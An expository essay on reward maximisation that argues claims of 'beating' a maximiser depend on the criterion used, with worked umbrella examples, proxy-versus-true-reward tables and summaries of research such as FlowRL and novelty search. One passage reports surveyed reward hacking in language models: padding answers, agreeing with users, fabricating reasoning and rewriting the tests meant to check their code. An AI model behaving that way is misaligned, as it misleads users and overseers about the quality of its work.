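# Why "beating" a reward maximiser depends on the performance criterion

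## What it means to outperform a reward maximiser

In decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores), a reward maximiser is a decision rule that selects a policy with the highest expected reward among those available. The *reward* is a number assigned to an outcome or to a whole history of events. A *policy* is a complete rule for what to do in each situation that can arise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) formally defines a policy as a mapping from the history of past actions and observations to probabilities over the next action. *Expected* reward is the average of the rewards a policy might bring, weighted by their probabilities.

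People sometimes claim that a rival decision rule, such as a habit, a rule of thumb, or a policy of avoiding the worst outcome, beats a reward maximiser. Such a claim needs a *criterion*, which is a measure for ranking the two rules that includes a way to reduce an uncertain prospect to a single number. Without a criterion, the claim can be read in two ways, and short proofs show that it is false on one reading and true of almost any rival on the other.

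### An umbrella and three policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates decisions with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when it might rain. The choice has three possible outcomes. A walker who takes the umbrella is encumbered and dry in either weather. A walker who leaves it behind is wet if it rains, and free and dry if it doesn't.

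To turn this into a problem for a maximiser, suppose the rewards are 6 for encumbered and dry, 0 for wet, and 10 for free and dry, and the chance of rain is one half. Before leaving, the walker can read a forecast that is correct 80% of the time in both kinds of weather. Three policies are worth comparing: *Always* takes the umbrella, *Never* leaves it at home, and *Forecast* takes it exactly when the forecast is for rain.

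Forecast's expected reward is calculated from four cases. With probability 0.4, it rains as predicted and the walker has the umbrella (reward 6). With probability 0.1, it rains after a dry forecast (0). With probability 0.4, the day is dry as predicted (10). With probability 0.1, the walker carries an umbrella on a dry day (6). The expected reward is therefore 2.4 + 0 + 4 + 0.6 = 7.

| Policy | Chance of 0 | Chance of 6 | Chance of 10 | Expected reward | Worst outcome |
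|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Never | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 0 |

A reward maximiser with these three options selects Forecast. But someone who compares policies by their worst outcome should choose Always, which guarantees 6, while the other two risk 0. Someone who cares only about the chance of walking free and dry should choose Never, which gives a 50% chance, compared with 40% for Forecast. The best policy changes with the criterion, even though the weather, the forecast and the rewards stay the same.

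### The basic result

Let Π be the set of available policies, R the reward, and J(p) = E[R given p] the expected reward of policy p. A reward maximiser selects a policy p\* with the highest J in Π, so no policy in Π has a higher J than p\*.

No q in Π can have J(q) > J(p\*), because p\* is defined as a member of Π with the highest value of J.

The same holds when the decision stretches over many steps. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter considers an agent that acts, observes and collects a reward in each of m rounds. He defines the value of a policy as its expected sum of rewards and the optimal policy as one that maximises this value. By definition, no other policy can have a higher value than the optimal one, and Hutter rightly introduces this inequality with the word "Obviously".

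The result is about expected reward, so a single day can't refute it. On one day in ten it rains after a dry forecast, and the walker who always carries an umbrella does better than the one who trusted the forecast. On another day in ten it stays dry after a forecast of rain, and the walker who never carries an umbrella does better.

The result also gives no evidence that a reward maximiser is any good. The proof relies only on p\* maximising the expectation of R, so it works equally well for a perverse R. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that inverting the rewards, by replacing each r between 0 and 1 with 1 − r, turns a reward minimiser into a reward maximiser. We can invert the rewards in the umbrella case by replacing r with 10 − r, and add a fourth policy, *Contrary*, which takes the umbrella exactly when the forecast is dry. On the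 original rewards, Contrary is the worst of the four, with an expected 4. On the inverted rewards it scores 6, ahead of Never at 5, Always at 4 and Forecast at 3. A reward maximiser would now choose Contrary, and no available policy beats it, even though it gets the walker soaked on 40% of days.

If performance is measured by the maximiser's own expected reward, "nothing outperforms a reward maximiser" is true by definition. Whether the walker is well served depends on R.

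### A criterion for every rival

R can also be chosen so that a rival policy beats the reward maximiser p\*. Suppose the rival q is deterministic, meaning that it fixes one action for each situation. Let R give a history a score of 1 if every action in it is the one q would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. Following q always produces a matching history, so q scores 1. Any other policy scores the probability that it never departs from q, so q beats every policy that has some chance of departing. This includes p\* whenever its behaviour differs from that of q.

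The criterion for Contrary is "1 if the walker did the opposite of what the forecast suggests". Contrary scores 1, and Always and Never score 0.5 each because the forecast is for rain half the time. Forecast, which maximises the original reward, scores 0.

Policies that differ only in situations that never come up produce the same histories, so this criterion can't separate them. A rival can therefore outperform the maximiser only if it behaves differently in some situation the maximiser might reach.

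The other is about rivals that randomise. An appendix to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy, random or not, is optimal for some reward function in any environment. The construction gives a reward of −1 to each action that the policy never takes. This makes a deterministic policy the only optimal one, but a randomising policy ties with every policy that uses only the actions it sometimes takes. A walker who tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella sometimes takes each action, so all the umbrella policies tie. But a rival needs to beat only p\*, so we can use a different criterion that gives 1 if the history contains an action that p\* would not have taken and 0 otherwise. When p\* is deterministic (Hutter notes that a value-maximising policy can always be chosen that way), it scores 0, and any rival with some chance of departing from it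 scores more on average. The coin-tosser departs from Forecast half the time, so it averages 0.5 while Forecast scores 0.

Several authors have used versions of this construction for different purposes. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, assigns a utility of 1 to each step where the action is the one the policy would take, and 0 to every other step. He uses this against the argument that a highly intelligent system must pursue goals because it must look like an expected utility maximiser. He replies that if every possible policy maximises some utility function, looking like a maximiser implies nothing about goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates the point with a creature that only twitches, whose behaviour is also consistent with maximising some utility function.

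Scoring each step separately needs care when a policy can affect how long the game lasts. Suppose the rival's first action ends the game, for a total of 1. Another policy takes a different action on the first step, which keeps the game open for nine more, and then does what the rival would have done in each of those. It collects 9, so the rival loses under a criterion designed to favour it. Scoring the whole history avoids this problem, because a single departure permanently disqualifies the history. Leike, Krueger and colleagues build their example that way, with a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to a chosen set H. In their case H contains the histories of well-aligned behaviour, and the construction shows that *some* reward function would produce such behaviour. They call the example trivial, and go on to ask whether a trained model could represent such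 a reward or learn it from a reasonable amount of data, which the existence of a suitable reward function doesn't settle.

A critic can also leave the rewards unchanged and tailor the probabilities. Leike and Hutter do this to AIXI, an idealised reward maximiser that Hutter defined, which spreads its belief over all computable environments. The weights are its prior, the probabilities it starts from before any evidence. A standard measure of machine intelligence averages a policy's reward over the same environments, also with prior weights. If the measure and AIXI share a prior, AIXI gets the top score, which is the basic result again. If the critic may choose the measure's prior, AIXI can come out near the bottom. Suppose that in one environment AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever, while any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. If the measure's prior gives this environment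 a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some prior puts its score as close to the top as one likes.

Without a stated criterion, the claim "X beats the reward maximiser" can mean two things. If it means that X obtains more of the expected reward that the maximiser maximises, under the same probabilities and from the same set of policies, it is false for every X. If it means that X does better on some criterion or other, it is true of every X with any chance of acting differently from the maximiser, including the coin-tosser, the twitching creature and the walker who defies the forecast, so it gives no reason to prefer X.

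X's behaviour alone doesn't show what X was aiming at, either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. For any policy, they construct three pairs that produce it. In the first, the reward is 1 for each action that matches the policy and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In the second, that reward function is negated and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. In the third, the reward is always zero and the planner outputs the policy whatever the reward function is. The same behaviour could therefore come from an agent that fully achieves its aim, one that completely fails at the opposite aim, or one that has no aim.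 Anyone who claims that X outperforms a reward maximiser has to get the performance criterion from something other than X's behaviour.

Restricting the criterion makes it possible to be wrong about which policy performs better. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* assigns value only to the final state and sets every earlier reward to zero. Its discussion calls this choice "load-bearing" because, if the earlier rewards can be chosen freely, any policy is optimal for some set of them. In the umbrella case, suppose the criterion is the expected score of the outcome alone, where f is the score for being free and dry and w is the score for being wet. Forecast and Contrary lead to "encumbered and dry" equally often, so that score cancels, and Forecast's expected score exceeds Contrary's by 0.3 × (f − w). If being free and dry scores higher than being wet, Forecast therefore beats Contrary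 on every criterion of this kind.

### What the basic result takes for granted

The claims worth arguing about lie between the false reading and the empty one, and each drops at least one of the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that both sides use the same reward, probabilities and set of policies, that a maximum exists and that the maximiser finds it. It also assumes that choosing takes no time or other resources, and that outcomes depend on what the walker does, not on the rule she used to choose it.

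If the reward of 0 for getting wet was a bad guess and should have been −20, the maximiser still uses the old figures and chooses Forecast. Under the corrected figures, Forecast is worth 5, while Always is still worth 6. A proxy reward (the stand-in that the maximiser is given) can differ from the true reward in the same way.

Wrong probabilities have a similar effect. If the forecast is correct only half the time, Forecast yields 5.5, and Always beats it again. Hutter observes that, in general, a policy based on a better estimate of the true environment does better in that environment because it fits it more closely, but probably does worse in others. The significance of such a win therefore depends on whether the rival's better estimate came from knowledge or luck.

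The comparison also depends on the set of policies available to each agent, which is easy to overlook. A walker without a forecast can choose only between Always and Never (or a coin toss between them), so the best she can do is 6. Her neighbour reads the forecast and averages 7. This difference is little evidence about their decision rules, because it would disappear if the walker had the forecast too.

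Some decisions have no best option. Suppose a player names any whole number n from 1 upwards and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n. Naming 2 gives 0.5, and naming 10 gives 0.9. Larger numbers always give larger rewards, which get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. Randomising doesn't help, because the expected reward is still below 1, and some number gives a higher reward than that. This game therefore has no policy with the highest expected reward, so it has no reward maximiser in the sense defined above. The basic result is still true, but it doesn't apply to this game.

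The usual fix is to settle for a choice that is nearly the best, within a margin set in advance. With a margin of 0.01, for example, an agent can name 100. A rival who names 101 still wins, but only by about 0.0001, and no rival can win by more than 0.01. If a claim to beat a maximiser rests on a case like this, the size of the win matters more than whether there was one.

Leike and Hutter state conditions under which an optimal policy exists: rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and observations, and a discount that gives all future steps a finite total weight. The number game has bounded rewards but no optimal policy, because it allows infinitely many actions. Restricting which policies are allowed can also leave no optimal one. AIXI attains the top score on the intelligence measure that shares its prior, but no computer program can implement AIXI, and none attains that score.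 Programs can come arbitrarily close, for instance by storing AIXI's first k actions in a table and doing anything afterwards, since with a large enough k the later steps have little effect on the score. So, as in the number game, every computable policy is outscored by another.

Even where a maximum exists, a system built to find it may fail to. Leike, Krueger and colleagues list reasons why a trained agent can fall short even with a good reward function, including rewards that are too sparse and too little exploration. Outperforming a system that tries to maximise reward but falls short is a real achievement, but it is different from beating p\*.

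Hutter sets aside computational issues, which are also left out of the basic result, but a walker can't ignore them as easily. If the time and bother of working out the best policy reduce her result by 1.5, she ends with 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. A friend who grabs the umbrella without thinking keeps 6, so he does better overall with a worse policy.

The last assumption is built into the usual formalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's set-up, the state of the world and the act together determine the outcome. In Hutter's, what the agent observes next depends on the history of actions and observations. Neither includes the reason behind an act. Suppose a host can tell how her guests make decisions, and gives a bonus of 2 to anyone who carries an umbrella purely out of habit. A guest with the habit gets 8. A guest who calculates gets 6 for carrying the same umbrella in the same weather, and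 can get at most 7 from any calculated policy. A defender of the maximiser can answer that "acquire the habit" should have been on the list of policies, in which case the maximiser would select it. The dispute is then about which options were available to each guest.

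## Which maximiser is compared: the ideal policy, the learning algorithm or the stated goal

The basic result applies to p\*, a policy that already has the highest expected reward. People also use "reward maximiser" for an algorithm that searches for such a policy, and for an agent that merely has the reward as its goal. Neither is guaranteed to reach p\*, so a rival can get a higher expected reward than either of them, even when the reward function, probabilities and available policies are the same.

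The walker without a forecast can choose Always (6 a day) or Never (5 a day on average). Suppose she doesn't know the chance of rain, so she tries each policy for one day and keeps the one that gave the higher reward. She keeps Never if the day she tries it is dry, which happens half the time, and otherwise keeps Always. Her expected long-run average is 5.5 a day. Her neighbour, who carries an umbrella out of habit and has never thought about rewards, averages 6.

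The neighbour has beaten a learning algorithm whose only objective is reward, but he hasn't beaten the best policy available without a forecast, because his habit is that policy. If the walker tried Never for a hundred days before deciding, she would settle on Always about 98% of the time, and his lead would almost disappear.

Having a goal is even less of a guarantee of good performance than running a search. A beginner at chess may care only about winning and still lose to someone who plays memorised replies.

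### A goal with too little foresight

A designer who wants an agent to collect food normally rewards it for collecting food. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, questioned this practice. They scored each agent on the designer's reward but let the designer give it a different, *internal* reward to pursue.

Their first experiment uses a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. Eating it earns a designer's reward of 1, and a new worm then appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird, which can see the worm, looks a fixed number of steps ahead, adds up the rewards it could collect (with a slight discount for later ones), and takes the action with the highest total, breaking ties at random.

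Reaching a worm can require looking 8 steps ahead. If the bird looks only 4 steps ahead and the worm is 7 steps away, every plan has a total reward of 0, so all actions tie and the bird wanders at random. It has the right goal and knows where the worm is, but it doesn't plan far enough ahead to reach the reward.

The internal reward combined eating with a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently. The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c was the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place, so it was 0.5 after 2 steps and 0.95 after 20. It gave a short-sighted bird a reason to prefer one direction over another, so the bird explored systematically until a worm came within range.

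Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights at each planning depth and measured the designer's reward over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. At depth 0 the internal reward made no difference, because the bird didn't plan. From depth 8 upwards the designer's own reward already produced optimal behaviour, so no internal reward could improve on it. At the depths in between, the internal reward helped a lot. In some cases it was worth at least two extra steps of look-ahead.

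The second experiment had a more extreme result, in which a bird that pursued the designer's exact goal with an inadequate model of the world did much worse than one that moved at random. The bird had practically unlimited look-ahead, but it could see a worm only when standing on it, and it didn't remember which corridors it had checked. With the designer's reward as its goal, it ate about 2 worms in 200,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 1,200, and one with the best internal reward ate about 14,900. A more capable agent, which kept track of where the worm might be, ate about 23,000.

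Sorg and colleagues chose the internal reward by simulating many candidates and keeping the one that earned the most designer's reward. The designer's own reward was among the candidates, so the chosen one could hardly do worse. The interesting findings are how large the gap is and at what depth it closes. The experiment still included a search for the highest designer's reward, but the experimenters carried it out instead of the bird. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, takes an evolutionary view of the same problem, in which the pressure to reproduce favours creatures with useful internal rewards.

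### Searches that stop in a dead end

Many search algorithms make small changes to a policy and keep those that raise the reward. Such a search can stop at a *local optimum*, a policy that is better than all its close variants but worse than some quite different policy.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley built mazes that exploit this weakness. A neural network steers a simulated robot using distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the goal, and an evolutionary algorithm breeds better networks. In the ordinary version, a network scores higher the closer its robot finishes to the goal. Some dead ends run close to the goal, so a network whose robot drives into one and stays there scores well. Variants that turn back score worse and the algorithm discards them, even though the route to the goal passes through places with low scores.

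Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the goal when it chooses which networks to breed. It scores a network by how far its robot finishes from the nearest places where other robots have finished. Once many robots have ended up in a dead end, finishing there again gets a score near zero, and the search moves on to other parts of the maze. As a control, Lehman and Stanley ran the algorithm with random scores.

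| Score used for breeding | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not reported |

Novelty search solved the medium maze about three times as fast as goal-based search, averaging 18,274 evaluations against 56,334. In the hard maze, goal-based search did no better than scoring robots at random. Novelty search lost its advantage when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, because a robot could then finish somewhere new by driving into the empty space outside.

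A run counted as solved when a robot finished within five units of the goal, which is also close to the highest possible score for closeness. So novelty search won on the reward that the other algorithm was trying to maximise. Its 39 successes, against 3 for the other algorithm, measure how reliably each found a near-maximal policy. They don't show that novelty search found a policy better than the maximum, because nothing in this maze scores higher than reaching the goal.

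### Slow gradients and helpful mistakes

Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses *policy-gradient* methods. These sample answers from the model, score them, and shift the model's probabilities slightly in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that such training sometimes reaches a high true reward sooner with a wrong reward than with the right one.

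In the simplest case they analyse, each possible answer y has an adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training changes the score at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer, r(y) is its reward and V is the model's current average reward. Answers with above-average rewards gain, but the gain is proportional to how often the model already gives them. A rare excellent answer can therefore lose ground to a common mediocre one.

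Shang and colleagues illustrate this with rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. Suppose the model initially gives the best answer with probability 0.01, the mediocre one with probability 0.2, and each of 79 bad answers with probability 0.01. The expected reward V is then −0.62. The score of the best answer grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and that of the mediocre answer at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer becomes less likely at first.

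The model then gets stuck for a while. Once it gives the mediocre answer almost every time, V is close to 0.8. The best answer is now only 0.2 above average and the model hardly ever gives it, so both factors in the formula are small.

If the designer mistakenly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, V starts at −0.98, so the best answer is the only one above average and its probability rises from the beginning. The mistake removes the distraction but leaves the best answer in first place, so a perfect optimiser would give the same answer under either reward.

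Shang and colleagues prove that training with the mistake can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best answer starts out rare enough, but the speedup their proof guarantees grows slowly. If the best answer has initial probability p, training takes at most on the order of 1/p with the mistake and at least on the order of 1/p^(14/13) without it. Making the best answer a thousand times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio between the two times by a factor of only about 1.7, although the real ratio could grow faster. The theorem assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, and answers whose scores don't affect each other except through the shared average.

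The researchers tested the stalling effect on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They trained it to satisfy two constraints in the same response, where one constraint might be to start with a verb. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled answer with others to the same prompt. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, the model could learn only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In an appendix, the researchers also report that partial credit sometimes succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

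Shang and colleagues treat the all-or-nothing reward as the true one. Their experiment then supports the stalling mechanism but isn't an example of a helpful mistake, because the model trained on the true reward did better. It would be an example for a designer who valued a half-correct response at 0.5. For her, the all-or-nothing reward is the mistaken one, but a model trained on it could still earn more of the reward she cares about than a model trained on that reward directly.

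It is hard to know in advance which of a reward model's mistakes will help. Shang and colleagues devised ways to grade reward models without penalising errors that are likely to be harmless. These grades usually predicted the improvement from training better than the standard measure did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### FlowRL

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present their method as a move away from reward maximisation. They compare it with GRPO and PPO, another widely used policy-gradient method, on mathematics and programming. They argue that both of these methods tend to settle on the dominant line of reasoning and neglect rarer ones that also work.

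FlowRL instead aims for a particular spread of answers. The target probability of an answer is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(β r(y)),

where π₀(y) is its probability before training and β sets how strongly reward counts. For each question the model samples eight answers, and the algorithm compares the logarithm of each answer's current probability with the logarithm of its target. Training then reduces the squared difference. The target also needs a normalising constant, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and a small neural network learns to estimate it. Zhu and colleagues add a correction for answer length and another, called importance sampling, for answers that came from a slightly older version of the model.

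This target is closer to reward maximisation than it sounds. Suppose a question has three possible answers that are equally likely before training, two correct (reward 1) and one wrong (reward 0). A reward maximiser gives only correct answers, in any proportion. With β = 2, the target is correct 93.7% of the time. With β = 15, the value Zhu and colleagues use, it is wrong less than one time in a million. The target also splits its probability equally between the two correct answers, which a maximiser can do without losing any reward.

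Zhu and colleagues prove in an appendix that matching the target amounts to maximising the sum of reward, entropy (a measure of how spread out the answers are) and a term that favours answers that were likely under the original model. FlowRL is therefore also a maximiser, but it maximises this sum rather than reward alone.

Its reported results are better on average than those of the other methods:

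| Method | Maths, 32B model | Maths, 7B model | LiveCodeBench (programming), 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.68% | 23.02% | 30.68% |
| GRPO | 38.34% | 32.48% | 32.75% |
| PPO | 43.25% | 31.98% | 35.10% |
| FlowRL | 48.39% | 35.63% | 37.43% |

The figures are average accuracy over 16 answers per question, so FlowRL didn't win by getting credit for one correct answer among many, as it could under a pass@k score. With the 32B model, PPO beat FlowRL on the AIME 2024 competition problems, 26.87% to 23.95%, and both PPO and GRPO beat it on AMC 2023. FlowRL's lead came largely from three other sets, including MATH-500, where it scored 80.75% against PPO's 69.17%.

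GRPO's results suggest how far these algorithms were from the maximum. On the Minerva problem set, the 32B model scored 26.99% before training and 18.95% after GRPO. A maximiser of accuracy on those problems would have scored at least 26.99%, because it could have kept the original policy.

FlowRL's success also depended on details of the search, not only on aiming for a spread of answers. Without importance sampling, its 7B average fell from 35.63% to 26.71%, well below PPO and GRPO. With β = 5, it was 31.34%, also below both.

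In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced FlowRL's learned estimate of Z with random noise, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 35.61% to 36.19%. They also found exploding gradients in 55 of 421 steps in FlowRL's training logs. In their tests, FlowRL failed to converge on larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input. Two of the researchers had also worked on FlowRL, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

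The noise result is evidence against the network that estimates Z, but not much evidence against the target. Z adds the same amount to the calculation for every answer to a given question, and in the idealised version of the method this has no effect on the average update. Liu and colleagues keep the target, estimate Z from the sampled answers instead, and report stable training. Their 14B model reached a rating of 2048 on the programming site Codeforces, 144 points above FlowRL's.

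### Would the result survive perfect optimisation?

One way to see what such a win establishes is to ask whether the rival would still be ahead if both sides had unlimited foresight, data and training time, and the reward stayed the same. Sorg and colleagues came close to running this test when they increased the bird's look-ahead to 8 steps, and the advantage vanished. On the three-answer question, a perfect reward maximiser would tie with FlowRL or beat it slightly.

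Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations is a common remedy for poor exploration, but an agent with such a bonus would sometimes fall behind one that maximises reward alone. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* reports that these bonuses help in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but don't consistently beat simple exploration strategies across Atari games. They can also change which policy is best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent neglects its task for a source of endless random novelty.

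Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 every ten steps and the screen gives a bonus of 0.5 at every step. A weak learner might find the task only because the bonus made it explore. A perfect optimiser of the combined reward would watch the screen forever and get no reward from the task. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell give conditions that limit this kind of harm.

A result that disappears under perfect optimisation can still be very useful, since nobody has unlimited foresight or training time. It is evidence for a better way to search, or for a better goal to give a limited agent. It gives no reason to think a policy with less expected reward would be preferable.

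FlowRL might keep part of its benchmark lead even over a perfectly optimised reward maximiser, because the benchmarks contain different questions from the training set. Two models could both answer every training question correctly and still differ on new ones, and a model that knows several ways to solve a problem might do better. If so, reward on the training questions was only a stand-in for the accuracy Zhu and colleagues wanted. When a rival would still be ahead after perfect optimisation, the maximiser may have had the wrong reward.

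## Whose reward counts: the proxy or the true reward

The *true reward* is what designers want, but they often can't measure it or even write it down, so they give the maximiser a *proxy reward* that they can measure. For example, we care about education but measure test scores, and we care about health but count steps (Neth, *Against Proxy Optimization*). A proxy maximiser gets the highest expected proxy reward by definition, but a rival may get more true reward.

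### Three outputs, two rankings

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives an example in which a language model can respond to a prompt with one of three outputs. The true reward is the probability that the output is acceptable. The proxy puts a weight of 0.6 on the true reward and 0.4 on a spurious feature that happened to earn good ratings in the training data.

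| Output | Probability before training | True reward | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A proxy maximiser always gives output 3, which earns a proxy reward of 0.64 and a true reward of 0.4. The untrained model, which samples from its original probabilities, averages 0.55 on the proxy and 0.74 on the true reward. So the maximiser does better than the untrained model on the proxy but much worse on the true reward. A maximiser of the true reward would give output 1 and get 0.9.

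The proxy correlates well with the true reward on the untrained model's outputs (0.88), but the maximiser chooses an output that the untrained model gives only once in 50 times. If the proxy were slightly better, with a weight of 0.62 on the true reward instead of 0.60, output 1 would have the highest proxy reward, and the maximiser's true reward would rise from 0.4 to 0.9.

In practice, designers rarely maximise a proxy all the way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Gans derives the result: the probability of each output becomes proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ), the same form as FlowRL's target. A smaller λ means a weaker penalty and so more pressure to score well. Applied to the three outputs, the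 formula gives:

| λ | Chance of output 3 | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The true reward rises at first, because training moves the model from output 2 to output 1, and then falls as output 3 becomes dominant. Once λ is below about 0.008, the trained model has a lower true reward than the untrained one.

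The correlation predicts only the beginning of this curve. As 1/λ increases from zero, the true reward initially changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy across the untrained model's outputs. That covariance is positive here, so a little training helps. The end of the curve depends only on the true reward of the output with the highest proxy score, however rare that output was before training. Gans proves that if the proxy matched the true reward exactly, training at any value of λ would leave the model no worse than it started.

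*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys real behaviours that correspond to output 3. Models learn to write long answers, agree with the user, make up plausible reasoning, or rewrite the tests meant to check their code. Wang and colleagues attribute these behaviours to compressing many human aims into one score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and training pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce.

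Sometimes there is more than one true reward, because users want different things. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for caution, while answer B scores 0.5 and 0.8. A user who weights helpfulness at 0.7 and caution at 0.3 values A at 0.72 and B at 0.59. With the weights swapped, A is worth 0.48 and B 0.71. A model trained to maximise the first user's reward always gives A, so the second user would be better served by a system that can still produce both answers and picks one when it knows who is asking. Gans calls this loss a capability tax. He also notes that choosing later takes extra work, since the system has to generate several answers and select among them.

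### Disappointed or beaten

A maximiser can get less than its proxy predicted even if no rival does better. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, illustrate this with three options that are all worth 0. An analyst estimates each option's value with an independent, normally distributed error (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and takes the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, although any choice would yield 0.

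The analyst is disappointed, but she isn't beaten, since every other choice would also have given her 0. Smith and Winkler stress that this disappointment occurs even when each estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose values were overestimated. The average disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, since the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of the paper's simulated figures but did not change this pattern.

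The same selection effect can cause a real loss when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a manager knows that her current supplier is worth 0.5. New suppliers are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and her estimate of any new supplier has an error with a standard deviation of 2. The best prediction of a new supplier's worth is a fifth of her estimate, because 1²/(1² + 2²) = 0.2. If she estimates 2, she should expect 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 she gets from her current supplier.

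If the manager maximises naively, taking one such estimate at face value and switching whenever it is above 0.5, she averages 0.47. That is less than the 0.50 she gets if she ignores the estimate and never switches. If she discounts the estimate properly, by cutting it to a fifth, she switches only when the original estimate is above 2.5, and averages 0.53.

Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of discounting. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post named after their term, notes that their paper and a similar one published a year after it both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole set of options to estimate how much to discount. With the three worthless options, discounting would remove the disappointment but wouldn't change the choice, because it would shrink all three estimates by the same proportion.

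### When the highest proxy is still the best bet

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Aiming at the measure can still be the right decision. If the proxy score is all you know about each option, the best choice is the option with the highest expected true reward given its score. As long as that expectation rises with the score, this is the option with the highest score, even if the proxy is very noisy.

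In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) argues that some behaviour that looks like a Goodhart failure is optimal. His example is a robot that can move between squares and whose reward may count either the turns it spends in the left square or those it spends in the right. Suppose the robot has ten turns, gives the left-hand reward a probability of 51%, and gets no feedback. If we ignore travel time, staying on the left gives an expected reward of 5.1, and splitting its time equally gives 5.0. The robot should therefore never visit the right square, although staying on the left has a 49% chance of earning it nothing.

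The answer changes if each extra turn adds less reward than the one before. If the reward is the square root of the number of turns in the correct square, staying on the left gives an expected 0.51 × 3.16 = 1.61, while an equal split gives 2.24 under either reward. A robot that used the linear reward would then score lower than one that divided its time equally. *When Goodharting is optimal* similarly argues that we fear extreme behaviour because we implicitly know something about the true reward that we haven't managed to include in the calculation.

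The proxy's errors also matter, especially how often very large ones occur. Suppose the true rewards of the options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with the same distribution. The expected true reward is then half the proxy score, so it always rises with the score. Now suppose that one error in a hundred comes from a normal distribution ten times as wide.

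| Proxy score | Expected true reward, ordinary errors | Expected true reward, one error in 100 from the wide distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.08 |

A score of 4 usually comes from a good option with some luck, while a score of 8 almost always comes from a near-average option with a huge error. The wide distribution resembles a *heavy tail*, in which extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors are truly heavy-tailed, for instance if their probability falls only as a power of their size, the expected true reward falls back to 0 as the score grows.

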